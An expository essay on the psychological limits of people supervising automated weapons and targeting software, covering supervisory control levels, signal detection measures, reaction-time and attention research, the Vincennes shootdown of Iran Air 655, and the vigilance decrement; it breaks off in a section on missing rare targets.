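# Human Limits in Supervising High-Volume Machine Data, and the Design of Autonomous Weapons

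## The supervisor's task and the terms used

Armed forces use software to turn the output of radars, cameras and radio receivers into lists of things that may need a response, such as aircraft and missiles in flight, vehicles on a road, and buildings that may house a headquarters. People supervise that software, and weapons policy relies on them to catch its mistakes before a weapon acts on them. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) described similar civilian work in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft and hospital patient monitoring. They noted that the work requires a person to absorb a lot of information quickly, and that a single decision can cause heavy losses.

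A supervisor at an air-defence post, for example, watches a screen of tracks. Each track is the computed path of an object in the air, which the software labels as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or a ballistic missile. Most of the labels are right. A new track appears with the label "ballistic missile", and the system will launch an interceptor in forty seconds unless the supervisor stops it. Two more tracks appear during those forty seconds. Stopping the launch will let a missile through if the label is right, but allowing it may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft if the label is wrong.

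The forty-second example is invented, but the situation it describes is real. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report that the Patriot air-defence system engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with people monitoring. They also report an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 war in Iraq, and attribute them to misclassified tracks.

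To stop a wrong launch, the supervisor has to complete five steps:

1. Notice the item. The new track competes for attention with every other track on the screen.
2. Obtain evidence independent of the machine. This could be a radio call to the aircraft, a flight plan or a report from another radar. Reading the label a second time adds nothing, since the label is the thing in doubt.
3. Understand the evidence. A speed, a height and a heading have to become a judgment about what the object is and what it will do next.
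4. Decide. The supervisor either stops the launch or lets it run, often with some doubt remaining.
5. Act before the review window closes. The review window is the time between an item reaching the supervisor and the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. A correct decision in the forty-first second changes nothing.

The supervisor must complete all five steps, and doing one well does not make up for failing another. If a supervisor completes each step nine times in ten, given that the earlier steps went well, the chance of completing all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. At 99 per cent for each step, it is about 95 per cent. If any step is impossible, the supervisor can succeed only by luck. For example, an experienced officer with ample time but no information beyond the machine's own display cannot tell a plausible misclassification from a correct classification.

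### Supervisory control, consent and exception

In supervisory control, a machine carries out the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The idea grew out of spaceflight, where signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours to arrive, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it directly. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board. In his scheme, as Hawley and colleagues present it, the person works through one computer, which passes instructions to a second computer that runs the process. Information returns to the person by the same route.

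That route matters for the second of the five steps. A person at manual controls can often see the effect of an action, or at least read it directly from an instrument, whereas a supervisor sees what the computer presents. The supervisor therefore does not normally get evidence independent of the machine, and someone has to arrange for it.

Sheridan gave the supervisor five continuing functions: planning, teaching (instructing) the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. Catching an error in progress falls under monitoring and intervening. Planning and teaching come earlier, and they also govern what a weapon does, because a commander who limits the area or the types of target prevents some errors before monitoring begins.

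Sheridan also set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Most of the argument about weapons concerns two levels in the middle. At level five, which is control by consent or "human in the loop", the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, which is control by exception or "human on the loop", the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. The air-defence post above operates at level six. At level seven, the computer acts first and informs the operator afterwards, too late to stop that engagement.

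Consent and exception differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Under control by consent, a track that nobody notices triggers no launch, which prevents harm if the label was wrong but lets the missile through if it was right. Under control by exception, the system launches unless the supervisor stops it, so a wrong label leads to a launch if the supervisor overlooks it or reacts too late. Failures in the middle of the chain are dangerous under both. A supervisor who has no independent evidence, or who misreads it, can still press the key that approves, so consent guarantees that a person acted but not that the person checked anything.

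The same hardware can allow either kind of control. A Patriot crew can switch from a semi-automatic to an automatic mode to engage ballistic missiles. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which is control by consent. Control can also shift from consent toward monitoring. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for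 critical operational decisions.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs US practice. It includes weapons that a person can override, so a weapon under control by exception is autonomous even when its supervisor is attentive. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, provided that the operator decides which to engage.

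Other governments and organisations define the terms differently, and Just Security says "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The US wording may also change, since a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. It might rank buildings by the likelihood that they contain a command post and pass the list to an officer. The US policy directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include certain supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover software that only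 recommends targets. The law of war still binds the people who plan and order an attack based on the software's recommendation.

A supervisor who can veto an automatic interceptor's actions and one who approves entries on a list of recommended targets can have similar tasks. Both receive a classification that software made from data they may never have seen, and both need evidence from another source, with limited time to find and understand it. The second supervisor often has more time, and nothing happens without their approval. But a long queue can use up the extra time, and approving a target without evidence is no better a check than declining to veto an interception without evidence.

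In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) writes that a system that uses machine learning to identify a target and then leaves the decision to an operator is not autonomous as such, though some of its functions are autonomous to a degree. She also observes that users cannot always distinguish an automated system, which behaves predictably, from an autonomous one, which is less predictable, and that they may face very similar problems with both. Research on older and simpler automation is therefore relevant to newer weapons, although results from a factory or a cockpit still need testing in the new setting.

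### Four outcomes of a review

A machine's recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how well observers tell a signal (here, the machine's error) from background noise.

| | The recommendation is wrong | The recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|
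| The reviewer rejects or stops it | Hit: the reviewer catches the error | False alarm: the reviewer blocks a sound recommendation |
| The reviewer accepts it or lets it run | Miss: the error goes through | Correct rejection: a sound recommendation goes ahead |

Two of the names can mislead in a military setting. A hit means that the reviewer caught an error, not that a weapon struck its target. A correct rejection means that the reviewer rightly rejected the suspicion of an error and accepted the recommendation. The table covers only items that the machine put forward, so it leaves out a hostile aircraft that the software never flagged.

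An invented example shows why the four outcomes need separate counts. A machine makes 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones and 19 of the 190 right ones, for a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. This reviewer judges 178 of the 200 correctly, or 89 per cent. A second reviewer, who approves everything without looking, judges 190 correctly, or 95 per cent, but has a hit rate of zero. The second reviewer therefore has the higher overall accuracy despite catching no errors. At the first reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates, approving everything scores higher if fewer than one recommendation in eight is wrong, and lower if more are.

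A high hit rate proves little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, from the criterion, the readiness to reject. The right criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In the air-defence post, accepting a wrong recommendation (a miss) may destroy a friendly aircraft, and rejecting a right one (a false alarm) may let a missile land on a base.

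### Data volume, decision count and decision time

The common description of the supervisor's problem as "too much data" conflates three quantities. Data volume is how much the sensors record, in bytes or hours of footage. Decision count is how many items a person must judge. Decision time is how long the person has to judge each item, which may differ from the time a proper check requires.

The first two can vary independently. Video at five megabits a second takes about eighteen days to fill a terabyte, and all that footage of one compound may serve a single decision about whether to attack it. A feed of 100-byte text messages, each reporting one track, can deliver 600 items in an hour and total 60 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph. An hour of the message feed is harder to supervise than an hour of the video, though it contains a tiny fraction of the data.

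An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US publication on national security, describes two Ukrainian systems in which the other two quantities, the number of items and the time available for a decision, create separate problems. The Avengers platform analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. The pressure there comes from the number of items. A single post staffed around the clock would have about 50 seconds to validate each one, while a hundred reviewers working forty hours a week would have 20 minutes. The article does not give the number of reviewers, so we cannot tell from the weekly total whether any of them is overloaded. The problem for the Octopus interceptor, a drone that destroys incoming drones in mid-air, is time. It does not wait for a person to approve each interception, because in a mass attack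 the opportunity to intercept may last a fraction of a second.

Data volume, the number of decisions and short review windows need different remedies. Software that condenses footage into a summary reduces the volume a person has to watch, but the number of decisions may stay the same, or rise if the software finds more candidates. Extra reviewers reduce the number of decisions each person makes, but they don't add time to respond to an incoming missile. If the review window is shorter than the five steps take, no number of reviewers can complete them. The only remedies then are a longer window, for instance through earlier detection, or a decision people make beforehand about what the weapon may engage.

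Designers of supervised weapons therefore need to know under what conditions a person can reliably catch and stop a machine's error. "Reliably" means with a high hit rate across many items and a false-alarm rate that the mission can tolerate. "Stop" means to halt the error within the review window, so an error that the supervisor recognises even a second too late counts as a miss.

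## How much a person can take in and decide under time pressure

A supervisor judging a track has to remember several readings, choose a response, and often start on a second track before finishing the first. Psychologists have measured limits on each of these, mostly in laboratory tasks that take seconds and have a clear right answer. Applying those limits to a command post takes some care, because supervisors have training, colleagues and displays that laboratory volunteers lack.

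### Working memory

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at a given moment, such as the height, speed and heading of a track that an operator is comparing with a flight plan. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items they have just heard. The number falls only from about nine for binary digits to about five for short words, although a word carries far more information than a digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to "chunks", the units a person already knows. The letters FBICIA are two chunks for someone who knows of the FBI and the CIA, but six for someone who has heard of neither.

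Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven items was too high an estimate of short-term memory capacity, because people in many of the experiments could silently rehearse the list or group its items. When experimenters prevented this, the estimates clustered around four chunks.

The number of tracks a supervisor can hold in four chunks of working memory depends on experience. A novice who reads height, speed, heading and transponder code as separate facts may fill working memory with a single aircraft, whereas an experienced supervisor may hold "airliner climbing out on schedule" as one chunk. This saves memory, but the chunk contains an interpretation, and the supervisor may no longer have in mind the individual readings that would contradict it.

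The amount of memory a supervisor can spare also changes with the situation. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, imagine a submarine's fire control technician who reviews cyber alerts while managing contacts and planning weapon use. They argue that this technician has less spare capacity in a congested passage than on a quiet transit, so a system that sends the same number of alerts in both conditions will sometimes send too many. They propose estimating the technician's load from data the submarine already records, such as depth and the number of nearby contacts. They present this as a hypothesis and have not yet tested whether such data predict worse reviewing.

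### Two decisions close together

In a standard experiment, a person presses one key in response to a tone and another in response to a letter. If the letter appears within a few hundred milliseconds of the tone, the person responds to the letter more slowly, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. In a 1994 review, Harold Pashler explained the delay as a bottleneck. On his account, people can perceive the second signal while they work on the first, but they cannot choose the second response until they have chosen the first. If choosing the first response takes 300 milliseconds and the second signal is ready for a choice 100 milliseconds after the first, the second choice has to wait 200 milliseconds.

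Practice shortens the delay considerably, but it also appears outside simple key-pressing tasks. Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) found that drivers in a simulator braked later when they had just begun making an easy, unrelated choice. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) cite the refractory period as evidence that the brain's central processing is serial, and add that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot pursue many thoughts in parallel.

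A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to a supervisor with forty seconds to decide, but it could use up all the time available to stop an interceptor drone in its last moments of flight. Judgments that take longer than this can also delay one another, so a queue of them may use up the time available for review even when each is quick.

### Choosing among several responses

People take longer to respond when more signals are possible. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick measured this with an array of ten lamps and a key for each finger. His result, together with Ray Hyman's work the following year, became the Hick-Hyman law:

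RT = a + b log2(n + 1)

RT is reaction time and n is the number of equally likely signals. The constant a covers the time needed to see the signal and move a finger, and b is the extra time per bit. A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. The added 1 stands for the possibility that no signal has come, since the person also has to decide whether there is anything to respond to.

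If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.2 seconds per bit, a person facing one possible signal responds in 0.4 seconds. Three possible signals raise the time to 0.6 seconds, seven to 0.8 and fifteen to 1.0. Going from seven signals to fifteen therefore adds 0.2 seconds, the same as going from one to three.

Hyman also made some signals more likely than others, and found that average reaction time rose with the uncertainty of the whole set. *An information theory account of cognitive control* gives the uncertainty of two alternatives with probabilities p and q as −(p log2 p + q log2 q). Two equally likely alternatives carry 1 bit. If one of them occurs 95 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.29 bits, because the person can usually predict what is coming. When the unlikely one occurs, it carries 4.3 bits, and people respond to it more slowly.

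The slope b depends heavily on how naturally the response fits the signal. In 1959 J. A. Leonard asked people to press down with whichever finger they felt vibrating, and the number of fingers that might vibrate made almost no difference to how quickly they responded. The law also assumes a clear signal with a known correct response. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a launch has only two responses and can choose between them in well under a second once the right one is obvious. Before that, the supervisor has to obtain evidence and work out what it means, which takes nearly all the time in a sound review. A third option, such as holding fire to get a reading from another radar, should therefore add very little to the time it takes to choose.

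### The estimate of 10 bits per second

The Hick-Hyman slope of 0.2 seconds per bit also implies a processing rate of 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected such rates from nearly a century of research and from competitive games, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

Their leading example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with the 5 or 6 bits it would carry if every key were equally likely, and expert typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. At 1 bit per keystroke, the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. Meister put it another way in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second,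 and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key harder changes nothing in the text, so it adds no information. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes the rate as the uncertainty about the outcome that a person removes each second, given a task and a set of possible actions. Zheng and Meister's estimates for other tasks include these:

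| Task | Estimated rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in a reaction-time experiment | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising an object | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more information than a typist produces. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye can therefore transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, more than 100 million times the typist's output. Zheng and Meister consider several explanations for this gap and find none sufficient.

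Other neuroscientists objected to treating 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, but that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a far higher rate. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski argued this in a 2025 reply in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. A person keeping their balance on a rocking boat makes continual fine corrections to many muscles, and an estimate based on typing or card games leaves out these corrections.

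Much of the disagreement is about what to count. In Jiang's example, a skilled solver of a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while the fingers make many precise adjustments to carry out each turn. Zheng and Meister count the decisions, while Sauerbrei and Pruszynski want to include the adjustments. The dispute matters little for weapons supervision, because judging whether a track is an airliner is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei accepted the low rate for conscious tasks.

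Even for conscious tasks, the estimate depends on the experiment. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity at 3 to 4 bits per second, based on tests that varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), Lam and Zénon measured how much information people used to correct for the unpredictable movements of a target they were following. That rate rose with the difficulty of the task, which is evidence against a single constant speed. Ten bits per second is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

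These figures can't be converted directly into targets reviewed per minute. Suppose that one recommendation in twenty is wrong. The reviewer's choice to approve or reject then carries 0.29 bits on average, so 10 bits per second would allow 35 decisions a second, or about 2,100 a minute. Nobody can review targets that fast. The calculation counts only the bits in the answer and omits the evidence the reviewer has to take in. If each decision requires reading a 300-word report, the evidence comes to about 1,500 bits by the typist's measure and takes 33 to 54 seconds to read at the rates in the table. That allows between one and two decisions a minute, without any time to think or wait for a radio reply. The number of bits in a decision measures how far it narrows the possibilities, which has no fixed relation to the work of reaching it.

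### Tracking several moving objects

A supervisor watching a radar display has to follow several things at once. In 1988, Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested how many moving objects people can track by showing them ten identical ones moving at random. Some flashed at the start to mark them as targets, and the observers then had to keep track of those targets even though they looked the same as the rest. They could follow up to five. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone who checked the objects one after another would get at most about 40 per cent of the answers right on one version of the task. The observers got 87 per cent right, which suggests that people can follow several objects in parallel.

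In 2007, George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri showed that the number of moving objects a person can track, which writers have often taken to be fixed at four or five, varies with the objects' speed and spacing. Their observers could track as many as eight objects at slow speeds, but only one when the objects moved fast enough. People could also follow fewer targets when they had to pick them out from closer neighbours. Alvarez and Franconeri concluded that people divide a limited resource among the objects, and that a fast or crowded object needs more of it.

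The number of aircraft one person can follow therefore depends on how fast they move across the screen and how far apart they are. Zooming out slows the movement but packs the tracks closer together. A rule based only on a count will often misjudge the load. Conklin and colleagues suggest treating more than 15 contacts as a high load for the submarine's crew, but they also take distance into account and say their thresholds need calibration.

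These experiments also set an easier task than a supervisor's, because the observers only had to know which objects were targets. When Pylyshyn later asked people to remember which target was which, they did much worse, even while they still followed the targets' positions. At an air-defence post, confusing two tracks can be as dangerous as losing one.

### How time pressure changes a decision

People who hurry make more mistakes. Psychologists explain this with models of evidence accumulation, the best known of which is Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model (1978). In these models, a person takes in imperfect evidence, keeps a running tally for each option, and decides when one option leads by a set amount, called the threshold.

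A low threshold for deciding saves time but causes more errors, as an invented example shows. A supervisor gets a series of independent readings on an aircraft, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the supervisor decides as soon as "hostile" or "civilian" leads by two readings, a decision takes about 4 readings on average and is wrong 31 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of five takes about 19 readings and cuts the error rate to 12 per cent. Requiring a lead of eight takes about 37 readings and cuts it to 4 per cent. If a reading comes every two seconds, a lead of five takes about 38 seconds on average and a lead of eight about 74, so a supervisor with a forty-second review window usually doesn't have time to wait for a lead of eight.

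The other way to save time is to start with an expectation. Suppose the supervisor is already 88 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile, equivalent to a head start of five readings, and still requires a lead of eight. The supervisor now mislabels a hostile aircraft less than 1 per cent of the time and decides much sooner, but labels a civilian aircraft hostile about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent without the head start. This trade-off is sensible if 88 per cent of such aircraft really are hostile, but terrible if nearly all of them are airliners.

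The model fits a large body of laboratory data. In their 2008 review, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon describe how telling people to respond quickly lowers the threshold, and how making one answer more common shifts the starting point towards it. Most of the decisions in these experiments take a second or two, so applying the model to a judgment that lasts minutes and involves several people is an analogy. The model's assumption that readings are independent matters in both settings, because rereading the machine's label can make a supervisor more confident without adding evidence.

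### Expert recognition

Research on urgent decisions suggests that a short review window need not make experienced people choose carelessly. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about their hardest decisions. The commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of an action that usually worked, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Experts may need far fewer cues because they have learned which ones matter.

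In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes an air-defence case from the 1991 Gulf War. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast towards the American and British ships. US A-6 aircraft had been returning along the same route at about the same speed, often without identifying themselves. Riley believed almost at once that the contact was an Iraqi Silkworm missile, and the ship shot it down. The engagement took about ninety seconds. He was right, but could not explain how he had known. Klein's team later suggested that the missile, which flew lower than the aircraft, had first appeared on the radar farther from the coast than the aircraft usually did. Riley may have noticed the difference without being able to name it.

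It is hard to know how much this case shows about expert intuition, because Riley would have felt just as certain if the contact had been an A-6, and two American airmen might have died. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, worked with Klein on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), in which they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is correct.

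Combat meets these conditions in part. Aircraft and missiles move in patterns set by physical limits on speed, climb and turning, and a crew can learn those patterns over hundreds of exercises that reveal the right answer at the end. Judging intent is much harder. Real attacks on any one ship are rare, and an enemy tries to look harmless or changes tactics once the old ones stop working. Feedback is often late or missing. A crew that lets an aircraft pass may never find out what it was, and an officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside. Simulators supply feedback, but only about the situations their designers thought of, and a crew whose every exercise ends in an attack will learn to expect one.

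A person supervising a machine must also recognise the machine's errors, as well as the enemy's behaviour. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that soldiers with good character, trained intuition and a minimum of technical knowledge can responsibly use systems whose workings they cannot see. Their strongest examples concern the target, such as an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully attack but a decent soldier might spare. They are less convincing on catching machine errors. They acknowledge that users may be unable to predict an opaque system's mistakes, and that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months. A supervisor who has learned where one version goes wrong may have to start again with the next. By Kahneman and Klein's test, years of experience with radar tracks do not make someone an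 expert on a new classifier's mistakes.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas for Dubai about seven minutes earlier. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar data, displayed tracks to the crew and recorded its measurements. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official US investigation, could therefore compare the recordings with the crew's accounts.

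| | The ship's recorded data | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing continuously | Descending in the last part of the flight |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | Higher, and increasing |
| Transponder | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Identity | No evidence of a military aircraft | An Iranian F-14 fighter |

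Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed and that its data were consistent with an ordinary airliner. The Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because a crew member had left the transponder reader set to the airfield's range after the airliner had moved away. The reported descent has no comparable explanation.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, while the ship turned hard enough to throw loose equipment about. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. A hostile pilot might have ignored them, but an airline crew might not have been listening on a military frequency or might not have realised that the warnings were for them. The airline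 timetable was a poor check because the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer warned Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the warning.

The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. He thought that after the Mode II report, the crew member who passed on information about tracks had unconsciously fitted later readings to the story of an attacking fighter. He called this "scenario fulfillment". In an evidence-accumulation model, the crew started close to the threshold for "hostile", and one false reading moved them most of the remaining distance.

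The explanation is plausible, but Fogarty inferred it from the differences between the recordings and the testimony. Nobody measured the crew's stress, and the US military ran the investigation itself. Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He recommended only a letter of censure for the officer coordinating air defence, and the Secretary of Defense rejected that recommendation.

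Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation either. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, nearby and following the same aircraft, had judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is imperfect because he was not fighting gunboats and did not have to decide whether to fire, but his judgment shows that a person could reach the right answer from the available data within those minutes.

The crew needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it from a small panel and hold successive figures in working memory to compare them, in the middle of a battle. In a 2001 study of data quality in the disaster, Fisher and Kingma describe another possible source of the mistake. The combat system had changed the airliner's track number, and the original number had passed to a distant aircraft that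 was descending. When Rogers asked about the track by its old number, he may have received accurate information about that other aircraft instead of the airliner.

These accounts point to different remedies. If the crew misread the altitude because they expected an attack, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to reread the altitude and tell Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. If the track numbers caused the error, even a calm and careful second reading could have repeated it.

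## Finding rare errors in a long stream

The crew of the Vincennes had to judge one aircraft in the middle of a battle. Most supervisors usually work in calmer conditions, checking hours of nearly all correct output for a few errors. They catch a smaller share of those errors as a watch goes on and as errors become rarer.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who checks a recommendation ends up with some degree of suspicion that it is wrong. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong ones look normal and some right ones look odd. Signal detection theory treats each group as a bell curve of suspicion, and in the simplest version the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, marks how much suspicion the reviewer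 needs before objecting. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50 per cent) is 0 and z(84 per cent) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong at all. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to object. Here are three invented reviewers:

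| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 87% | 15% | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| C | 80% | 25% | 1.5 | −0.1 |

Reviewer B catches more errors than Reviewer A only because B objects on weaker suspicion. Reviewer C also catches more errors than A, but is worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If a unit's reviewers start rejecting more items after a warning from their commander, the extra rejections alone don't show that anyone is checking better.

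A real gain in sensitivity raises the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate, or lowers the false-alarm rate without lowering the hit rate. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, describes a 1961 symposium where a participant reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones after a day's practice. He supposed that they had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent corrected him at the blackboard, explaining that practice had moved the two curves apart, which meant the observers had become more sensitive.

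### The decline over a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. For two hours, his observers watched a pointer move round a blank face in regular jumps, like the hand of a clock, and reported the occasional double jump. He found, in results published in 1948, that accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

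Many later experiments have also found the steep early drop. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) caution in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that it describes group averages, and that individuals seldom follow the same curve. A commander therefore can't assume that every supervisor stays alert for exactly thirty minutes.

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether observers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion changed, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. He played people either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognise only by comparing it with a standard held in memory. Sensitivity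 fell only in the group that heard sounds at the fast rate and had to compare them from memory. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests people in each group became more reluctant to respond.

Later work has not settled the matter. When Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in 1995, they found some loss of sensitivity in the large majority, including many that Parasuraman's scheme would have exempted. More recent analyses suggest that the criterion does shift, and that people also have lapses in which they stop attending. Lapses complicate the older results because they can look like both a loss of sensitivity and a shift in the criterion. Suppose that reviewer A looks away for a fifth of the time and lets everything through during those periods. A's hit rate falls from 70 to 56 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 4 per cent.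 The formulas now give a d′ of 1.9 and a c of 0.8, so A seems both less able and more reluctant to flag items. But A performs as well as before while looking, so better evidence on the screen would not help.

### Depletion or boredom

According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the most common explanation of the decline is that watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources faster than a person can restore them. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which the decline was larger when the task was more demanding, and others in which lack of sleep made it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* adds evidence that accuracy fell further over time when people had to hold locations in working memory as they watched.

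The rival explanation is that watching is too dull to hold attention. People report that their minds wander more often as a session goes on. In some experiments they performed worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do, and they improved when the task was more varied. Rewards also improved performance, though only briefly. This counts against the depletion account, because a reward should not restore mental resources that have run out.

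If the first explanation is right, giving a bored supervisor a second duty would drain their mental supply sooner, but if the second is right, it would hold their attention. In one experiment, vigilance declined markedly under both low and high load but not under moderate load, so both explanations could be true in different conditions. A later study did not reproduce the pattern. A third proposal is that the mental supply stays constant while people gradually lose control over where they direct it. Hemmerich and colleagues report some support for this idea, but the correlation between loss of control and loss of vigilance was small, and another study found no loss of control over time.

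The decline tends to be worse when signals are faint, and smaller when people take breaks or set their own pace. Sounds are easier to monitor than sights. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that there was no decline for signals that stayed in view. Mackworth's double jump lasted only an instant, as a sudden change in a track's movement may, whereas a recommended target usually stays on the screen until someone deals with it. Mackworth's results therefore apply more directly to an air-defence watch than to reviewing a target list.

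The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance largely results from experiments that force people to watch something they have no reason to care about. In support of his view, a study of people reading mammograms, where a miss can be fatal, found no loss of sensitivity over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues point to declines among drivers of automated cars and in military monitoring, so high stakes don't reliably prevent them.

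### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare things that stay in view until they choose to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes this problem in radiologists and baggage screeners. In North American breast cancer screening, for example, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have the disease.

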